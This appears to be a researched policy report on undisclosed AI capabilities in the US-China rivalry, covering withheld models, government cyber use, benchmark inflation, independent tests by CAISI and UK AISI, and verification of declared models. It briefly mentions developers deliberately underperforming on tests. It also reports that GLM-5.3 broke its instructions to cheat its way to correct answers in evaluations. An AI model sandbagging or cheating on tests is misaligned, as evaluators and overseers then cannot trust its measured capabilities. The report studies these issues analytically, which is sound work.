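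OpenAI has split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" capability level in its safety framework. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the model existed in some form for at least 27 days before customers could use it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

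Outsiders knew another OpenAI model only by its results. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A claim OpenAI made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from the same model, so the model existed by then. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and mathematicians can judge those without access to the model. OpenAI says some of the other results could contain errors. A collection of successes also doesn't show how often the model failed or how much computing each proof took.

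#### What governments can use

These systems, all built by companies, show how the best existing model can be ahead of the best one the public can test, but they are not evidence that the American state has built a secret model. The state has had access to some of them, however. Anthropic let government organisations test Mythos Preview for several kinds of risk and used the results in its own assessment. In mid-April 2026, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks about deploying it within the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using it, although the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

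Reports of offensive use followed. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) repeats a claim that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar* cites current and former officials who described tests of whether Mythos could hack heavily protected foreign networks. These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources. If they are right, the NSA had expert help getting the most out of the model that few outside testers can match.

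The US government has not had steady access to the newest American models. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency's staff lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Allied governments have had to wait longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The British government's AI testing institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter. If friendly governments are a version behind, Chinese officials presumably know even less about the newest American models.

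### Military versions and bigger budgets

A developer can also adapt a model to one kind of work. Anthropic's comparison for Mythos 5.2 includes GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61 per cent on one of the two cybersecurity tests. Each company's models were given different tasks in that test, so the score does not show how GPT-6 Cyber ranks against Mythos.

Specialised models don't have to be near the frontier. Business Today's *Chinese defence AI reportedly trained using OpenAI, Anthropic outputs* describes a review by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. He read more than 60 papers in which Chinese military scientists allegedly distilled the reasoning of Western models into smaller ones they could run themselves. Possible uses include drone operations, cyber warfare and monitoring social media. An army benefits from keeping such a model's performance secret. The scientists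 published papers anyway, presumably because academic careers depend on them. Outsiders can therefore learn something about this work without seeing the models.

A government can get more out of even an unmodified public model by spending heavily on running it. Suppose a model finds a way into a particular network on 1 per cent of its attempts. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At Mythos 5.2's starting price of $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), 300 attempts that each produce a million tokens would cost $12,000, plus the cost of input. An intelligence agency would readily pay that for one important target. A tester would need $6 million to make as many attempts at each of 500 benchmark tasks.

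The calculation assumes that attempts fail for unrelated reasons and that the agency can recognise a success, which is easy with a break-in but hard with a forecast of what a foreign leader will do. An agency has good reason to hide how much it spends on a target, since the figure could reveal what it is after. Companies want the highest score they can get, and Anthropic's comparison mostly shows each model at its highest available effort. The shortfall is therefore likely to be larger in an independent test with a small budget than in a developer's own results.

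### Reasons to look weaker

A strong score can bring unwelcome attention. According to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and the controls remained in place until 30 June. Another company might decide to be less open about its models' cybersecurity capabilities.

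Chinese companies may soon face a similar choice. Export rules that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters and to models that rank in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a laboratory could avoid the size threshold by building models just under it. A laboratory could presumably also stay out of rankings or enter a weaker model. ChinaTalk names no laboratory that has acted on this incentive.

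Whether a government shows or hides its best system depends on what it wants a rival to do. It gains from looking weak if it hopes to avoid a strict cap or keep the advantage of surprise, and from looking strong if it wants to deter an attack or attract partners. Publicity about Claude Mythos has made an impression in Beijing. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used either against China. But showing a strong system can also spur a rival to build one. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos.

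### Adding up the months

A rough sum combines these causes, with each term in months of progress at the frontier:

undisclosed capability = release delay + elicitation shortfall + private specialisation − inflation of the public score

Release delay is how long a developer's best system has been ahead of its best system with a public score. For Mythos Preview, the delay had reached about 1.4 months just before Anthropic published the model's scores. It then dropped to zero, unless Anthropic already had a better model. If a state classifies its best system, the delay can last indefinitely.

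The elicitation shortfall is how much higher the public score would have been with stronger elicitation. Dividing it by the number of points the frontier gains each month converts it into months. If more effort would add 3 points on an index and the frontier rises by 1.25 points a month, the shortfall is 2.4 months. A developer can make the shortfall as large as it likes by deliberately underperforming in a test.

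Private specialisation covers gains from secret data, removed safeguards or training for a particular job. It applies only to the field in question, so the same programme may have a large total for hacking and a total near zero for mathematics. Some improvements, such as a private set of hacking tools, could count as either elicitation or specialisation, but they should be added to the sum only once.

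Inflation is the part of the public score that comes from leaked tasks or tuning for the test. It is subtracted because an observer who trusts the score credits the programme with progress it hasn't made. If inflation is larger than the sum of the other three terms, the total is negative, and the programme's best hidden system is weaker than its public score suggests.

Three invented programmes show how the sum behaves:

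| Programme | Release delay | Elicitation shortfall | Private specialisation | Inflation | Undisclosed capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that withholds its best model | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +5 months |
| Company that releases at once and tunes for benchmarks | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −2.5 months |
| Military copy of the second company's model | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | +0.5 months |

In the last case, the army has done a lot of secret work, but its system performs about as well as the model's public score would suggest.

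A rival would have to work with ranges. Suppose it believes that the delay adds 1 to 4 months, elicitation and specialisation add 0 to 3 months each, and inflation subtracts 0 to 6 months. The total could then be between −5 and +10 months. The four terms are unlikely to all be at their extremes, but a cautious government would still worry about the top of that range.

### Possible Chinese limits on release

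So far Chinese developers have published more of their best work than American ones have, and Beijing may be reconsidering this. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July 2026, cites three people familiar with meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law. It was unclear whether or when any limits would take effect.

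Reuters also found a possible template for such rules in an official journal of China's Supreme People's Court, which summarised a roundtable of legal experts held in May. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. Many Chinese customers could still describe the performance of a model restricted to domestic use, but a ban on public release could keep that information from the public. In the same month as the Reuters report, leaders of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

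The 16 October draft was milder than the toughest of these ideas. As ChinaTalk reads it, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the global top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that open-source exports could get automatic licences. Companies must already register such exports, although the rules are still in draft, and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October.

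The draft rules do not cover access through websites, apps and APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Foreign testers could keep scoring a model even if its developer never got a licence to export the weights, but they could not train it further or be sure that they were testing the version Chinese customers used. The rules would increase the elicitation shortfall more than the release delay. In the short run, the rules may even speed up publication, because they would exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

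#### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines what would happen if a Chinese laboratory built a model as capable as Mythos. Its writers present three hypothetical scenarios, with a fictional Z.ai model called GLM 6:

- Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, and officials learn what it can do at the same time as everyone else.
- Government ministries and important state companies get the model first, and China's intelligence service searches for weaknesses it can exploit abroad. Trusted technology companies follow after about two months, and other Chinese firms some months later.
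- The model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours.

Only the third scenario, written by Irene Zhang in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, would hide a frontier model for long. In it, the state takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the laboratory and lets it release only a weakened version. Three of Zhang's colleagues each gave this a 15 per cent chance. One of them, Aqib Zakaria, objects that officials would first have to know that the model was exceptional, and he doubts that Chinese regulators test for hacking or biological capabilities. Zhang replies that regulators are probably in close contact with the laboratories whatever the formal rules require.

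She also points out that China has many good laboratories, so it could take one model out of circulation and let the others catch up. This would make the third scenario hard to notice from abroad, because Chinese scores would keep rising as other companies released their models. The withheld model's absence might look like an ordinary delay.

#### Is there a secret Chinese frontier model?

No public evidence shows that China already has a secret frontier system. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models (2026) lists five findings, which cover the spread of open-weight models in the United States, the reasons for it, distillation, state support and security risks. None is about a secret frontier system, but the report has a classified annex, so the committee may know more than it has published. Vanguardia's account describes a Chinese equivalent of Mythos as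 possibly months away and does not claim that one exists.

In October 2025, China's internet regulator issued guidance to government agencies on using AI models. Zhang translates one passage as forbidding staff to put secrets into models that are not "secrets-informed", which implies that some models are approved for secrets. This is weak evidence of a stronger, unpublished system, because an ordinary DeepSeek model on a closed government network would also qualify, and the passage does not mention capability.

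Qian describes Americans who worry that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss. Training compute gives some idea of what a hidden model would require. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs of released Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A secret model at the draft rules' threshold of 10²⁶ would have taken five times as much compute, using chips that Chinese companies badly want for their own work.

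## What independent tests of Chinese models have found

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign governments can test the models on their own machines. American and British officials have done so repeatedly since 2025. The models have usually looked weaker in these tests than in the ones their developers chose.

The main tester is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier of publicly released American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

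### Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips in the cloud, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out mistakes in the set-up.

In three of the tests, the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same budget, which was 1 million weighted tokens on two of these tests and 500,000 on the third. Output tokens count in full towards the budget, new input tokens at 23 per cent and total input tokens at 2 per cent.

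The table gives CAISI's results as percentages, with an overall rating in points at the bottom.

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 81 | 79 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44 | 78 | 60 | 41 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 79 | 72 | 74 |
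| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46 | 79 | 63 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| All five | Overall rating | 800 | 1,260 | 999 | 749 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test and 5 or 6 points behind in science. But it trails by 34 points on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and by 33 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The largest gap is 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 hard hacking challenges. DeepSeek's score there is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

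CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, against 89.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40 per cent against 73.5.

### Turning scores into months

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of differing difficulty. AI models take the place of the students, and benchmark tasks take the place of the questions. The basic equation is:

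p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ (sigma), turns any number x into a probability by the rule σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). When capability equals difficulty, p is one half. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. Each of the five fields gets equal weight, as does each benchmark within a field.

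The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which equals e^(θ − δ) in this model. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the two capabilities. CAISI expresses capability in points, with each 200 points tripling the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, which gives:

ratio of odds = 3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12

If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should therefore have about a 93 per cent chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10 per cent, GPT-5.5's should be about 58 per cent. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16. The models' average scores on single benchmarks differ by less because each benchmark includes some tasks that both models solve and some that both fail.

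CAISI measures the lag in months by finding when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released roughly eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also rates about 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 eight months later, the American frontier rose by nearly 58 points a month. A 28-point error in DeepSeek's rating would then change the lag by only half a month. The choice of tests matters much more. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6, which CAISI rates 199 points higher.

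The equation also represents capability as a single quantity. DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly outscores Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and mathematics but scores well below it on hacking and software. A state worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking scores than from the average.

### Ceilings and leaked tasks

The mathematics tests cannot separate the models because both solve nearly all the problems. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent of a set of equally hard problems, a model with 12 times the odds of solving each one would solve 99.7 per cent, so a very large difference in capability would appear as less than 3 percentage points. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

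Chance can put the weaker model ahead on a test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Mythos Preview scored much higher on the harder tests, including 80.1 per cent against 41.7 on PortBench.

Benchmark tasks can also leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has trained on the answers can recall a solution instead of working it out, and the item-response model then overestimates its capability. Tuning a model for a public test has the same effect.

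DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 30 points lower on PortBench, a held-out test of software work, than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5.5 scores 3 points lower. The public score was therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's ability on unfamiliar software work. Contamination is one possible reason, for example if DeepSeek tuned its model for the public test. Another is that PortBench is harder in ways that expose weaker models, which could also explain why GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, drops 32 points and Opus 4.6 drops 19.

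### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 was somewhat more favourable to Chinese developers. Overall, the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

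CAISI also showed that a model's test scores can depend on how its instructions are worded. It tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without the prompt, the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, so a tester who had not looked for the developer's advice would have underestimated the model.

Later that month CAISI joined the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into the most powerful attack it can. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and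 an average of 76.2 for the leading American models.

Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the public would probably get less from them.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models finished in six or seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is the more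 reliable comparison. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes it easier than attacking a well-protected company.

#### The UK estimate

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The institute's comparable tests in 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ran The Last Ones ten times.

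On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got no further than Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. Chinese models may therefore be closer to American ones at individual skills than at combining them over many steps, although UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

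UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities. It also warns against applying its estimate outside cybersecurity, or assuming that Chinese models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### GLM-5.3 and the cyber gap

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports the company's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8 per cent that Z.ai gave for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, well below Mythos 5's 78.0.

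Outside testers broadly confirmed the improvement. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has defended its decision to restrict Mythos. But Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, measured more than twice the previous model's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

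The House committee concludes that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The announcement dates support this for models at the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The dates do not show that China had caught up, because Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 in June, and by Z.ai's own figures GLM-5.3 scored 24 points lower than Mythos 5 on ExploitBench.

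Some of GLM-5.3's correct answers may also deserve less credit. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. A benchmark that marks only the final answer would count a forbidden shortcut as a success, though the shortcut might be just as useful to an intelligence agency.

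The best recent result for Chinese models comes from a test by A Security, an Israeli company, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The company planted flaws in newly made web applications, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent per run, and four other American models did worse.

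This result is good evidence that contamination does not explain all Chinese success. But each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is one flaw. The American models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, and were commercial versions, whose safeguards may have held them back. The American models also have a clear lead in building attacks on a browser, which is a different task from finding flaws in web applications.

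### Why the estimates differ

The published estimates compare different models over different periods.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber only | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight with closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
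| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also cites an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that the lag is 4.4 months. Mozilla based its estimate on data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy.

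Epoch's two averages are compatible. One covers a longer period, which includes a time when Chinese models were as much as 14 months behind. The other covers only 2026 and includes open-weight models from any country.

Converting a gap in points to a lag in months can also make it look larger or smaller. Epoch finds that open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average in 2026, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart, but it puts the average lag at only four months. The lag in months can make a follower look closer than it is when the frontier has just jumped. Suppose closed models first reach 150 points on 1 January and jump to 158 in April. An open model that reaches 150 on 1 May is then 8 points behind the frontier, but it reached 150 only four months after closed models did.

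The date of the test matters too. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in July on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but fell to ninth by September as newer models appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by November Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that gap is due to a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

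#### Stanford's 2.7 per cent

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports a much smaller gap, with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on public leaderboards. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions quotes the Index as finding that the gap has "effectively closed". In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

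A percentage cannot be compared directly with a lag in months. When scores are near a test's maximum, as in the mathematics example, a gap of 2.7 points could mean a twelvefold difference in the odds of success. Percentage gaps are also misleading for chess-style ratings, which many leaderboards calculate from users' votes between pairs of answers. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 differ by 2.7 per cent, but adding 1,000 to both would reduce this to 1.6 per cent without changing either model. The meaningful figure is the 40-point difference, which implies that users would prefer the higher-rated model about 56 per cent of the time.

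Such a leaderboard can still be accurate about what it measures. If users see little difference between two chatbots' answers, the weaker one may be good enough for most of them. But a state negotiating limits on AI cares more about the hardest tasks, where the gap is larger.

### Objections to the government tests

CAISI's critics have good reason to want more openness. CAISI has not published PortBench, so DeepSeek cannot check it for faulty tasks or challenge the marking. The joint test of Kimi K3 compared it with American models that the institutes did not identify (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An outsider would also struggle to repeat the American results, because the public versions of those models have their safeguards switched on.

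CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China. Its first report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The Commerce Department oversees CAISI and administers export controls on chips. Its officials might welcome evidence that the controls are holding China back, or evidence of a growing threat that justifies stricter ones.

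CAISI's results could have a subtler bias because it runs Chinese models on its own servers but reaches American ones through their developers' cloud services. Held-out tasks stay private on CAISI's servers, but testing the American models sends them through computers that CAISI does not control. ARC-AGI-2's tasks are called "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them. There is no evidence that an American company trained on them, but a Chinese critic could reasonably question whether CAISI can rule it out.

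In response to the charge of selective testing, CAISI says it committed to its test suite before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped the tests on which DeepSeek did well. DeepSeek does score well in mathematics and science in CAISI's table. The suite could still have favoured American strengths from the start. CAISI could answer more of the criticism by letting a neutral institution inspect PortBench confidentially.

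Some of the evidence does not depend on trusting CAISI. The largest gap in its table comes from CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark, so DeepSeek could run it itself. UK AISI found a lag using its own tasks, although Britain is an American ally. Epoch, which is not part of any government, also finds one. CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to hijack it better than other open-weight models.

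Experience in ordinary use also gives the critics some support. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article by an AI researcher, finds that GLM-5.2 lived up to its reputation. The writer admits having wondered whether Chinese models could be as good as they looked, and doubts that distillation is the main explanation for their quality. This is compatible with CAISI's results, since a model six months behind a fast-moving frontier can still be excellent for everyday programming.

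Comparing models at equal token budgets may understate what cheaper models can do for the same money. UK AISI calculates that a full run of The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the steps where it usually stalls.

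### Which way public scores err

Public scores have tended to overstate the capabilities of released Chinese models. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. Those six months would count as inflation in the sum for undisclosed capability. Moonshot's figures similarly overstated Kimi K3's capabilities. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot. But a week after the model's release, the joint government test found it far behind the leading American models at hacking.

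Developers everywhere prefer benchmarks that suit their models, but there are exceptions. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 at building attacks. It gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 per cent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July, and Anthropic's researchers later found GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview similar. The set-ups may have differed, but in this case the developer's own score was a fair guide.

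The independent tests can also understate what the models can do. CAISI and UK AISI tested the models as their developers released them, and UK AISI did little to improve their performance. The eight-month lag is an estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro under CAISI's conditions, and a military copy with further training and a larger budget might do better.

CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so it does not cover systems that either country has not released. An observer who has learned to discount Chinese benchmark scores cannot apply the same discount to a secret programme, because its developers would have little reason to tune their model for public rankings in which it would not appear.

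## Checking the capabilities of models a state declares

Under an agreement to limit AI, each state could let the other test models that never appear in public rankings. Suppose China declares an unreleased model and American inspectors want to know whether it stays under an agreed cap on capability. China won't share the weights, because that would give the Americans the model itself, and the Americans won't share their test tasks, because Chinese developers could prepare for them. Chinese inspectors testing an American model would face the same problem.

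*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking declared work into two tasks. Inspectors must first verify that the host state made its models and outputs as it claims, then that the models have the properties the agreement requires. Testing a public product would not be enough for either task. A dishonest host might recognise the inspectors' queries and answer them with a different model, and a model's answers would reveal little about how developers trained it.

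### Fixing the weights with a fingerprint

The inspection begins with a declaration, which in the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe covers the model's weights, its training code, the data used in training and deployment, and records such as intermediate results. The host can keep these files and give the inspectors only a cryptographic hash of each one, a short number computed from the file, whatever its size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, and changing a single weight changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two different files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

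Inspectors can use the fingerprint, a hash of the declared model file, to confirm that a file the host produces later is the same one, so the host can't swap in a weaker model undetected after learning which tests are coming. Both sides need to trust the mathematics of the hash function, and the inspectors must receive the fingerprint before anyone chooses the tests.

A file's fingerprint doesn't show whether the file contains a frontier model, a weak one or random numbers. It also identifies only exact copies. If engineers round the weights so that the model runs on cheaper chips, the fingerprint changes completely, although the model behaves almost as before. The host would therefore have to declare every version it uses. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests a rule under which developers would submit fingerprints of every checkpoint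 (a copy of the model saved during training) and of the software they use to run the model.

### Re-running samples of the training

The host must next show that the declared training produced the declared weights. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them, and gives the inspectors fingerprints of all these files. The inspectors later pick some intervals at random. For each one, a secure computer loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the declared steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match supports the host's account of that interval.

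The host doesn't know in advance which intervals the inspectors will pick, so a small sample can be enough. If a fraction f of the record is false and the inspectors check n random intervals, then:

chance of finding a false interval = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the inspectors check 30 intervals, they have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that falsified a tenth of its record. If the host falsified only a hundredth, they need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. The length of the training run doesn't affect these numbers, but it does affect how much computation the check takes. If a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about as large as any used to train a released Chinese model, is divided into 10,000 intervals, re-running 300 of them takes 6 × 10²³ operations, or 3 per cent of the original run. A thousand H100s would need about 17 days.

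Saving checkpoints also requires a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra values that training needs, so 10,000 would fill 140 petabytes. A developer could save a tenth as many, but repeating the training between two consecutive checkpoints would then take ten times as much computing.

Sampling often misses small changes. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little compute. A short final stage of training can change a model's behaviour considerably, so inspectors would do better to repeat the last part of training in full, though repeating all the later training would take too much compute.

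A host might also design fake data and code that pass the sampling. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem. Even a perfect record of one training run would not rule out unreported runs in the same data centre.

#### Rounding errors

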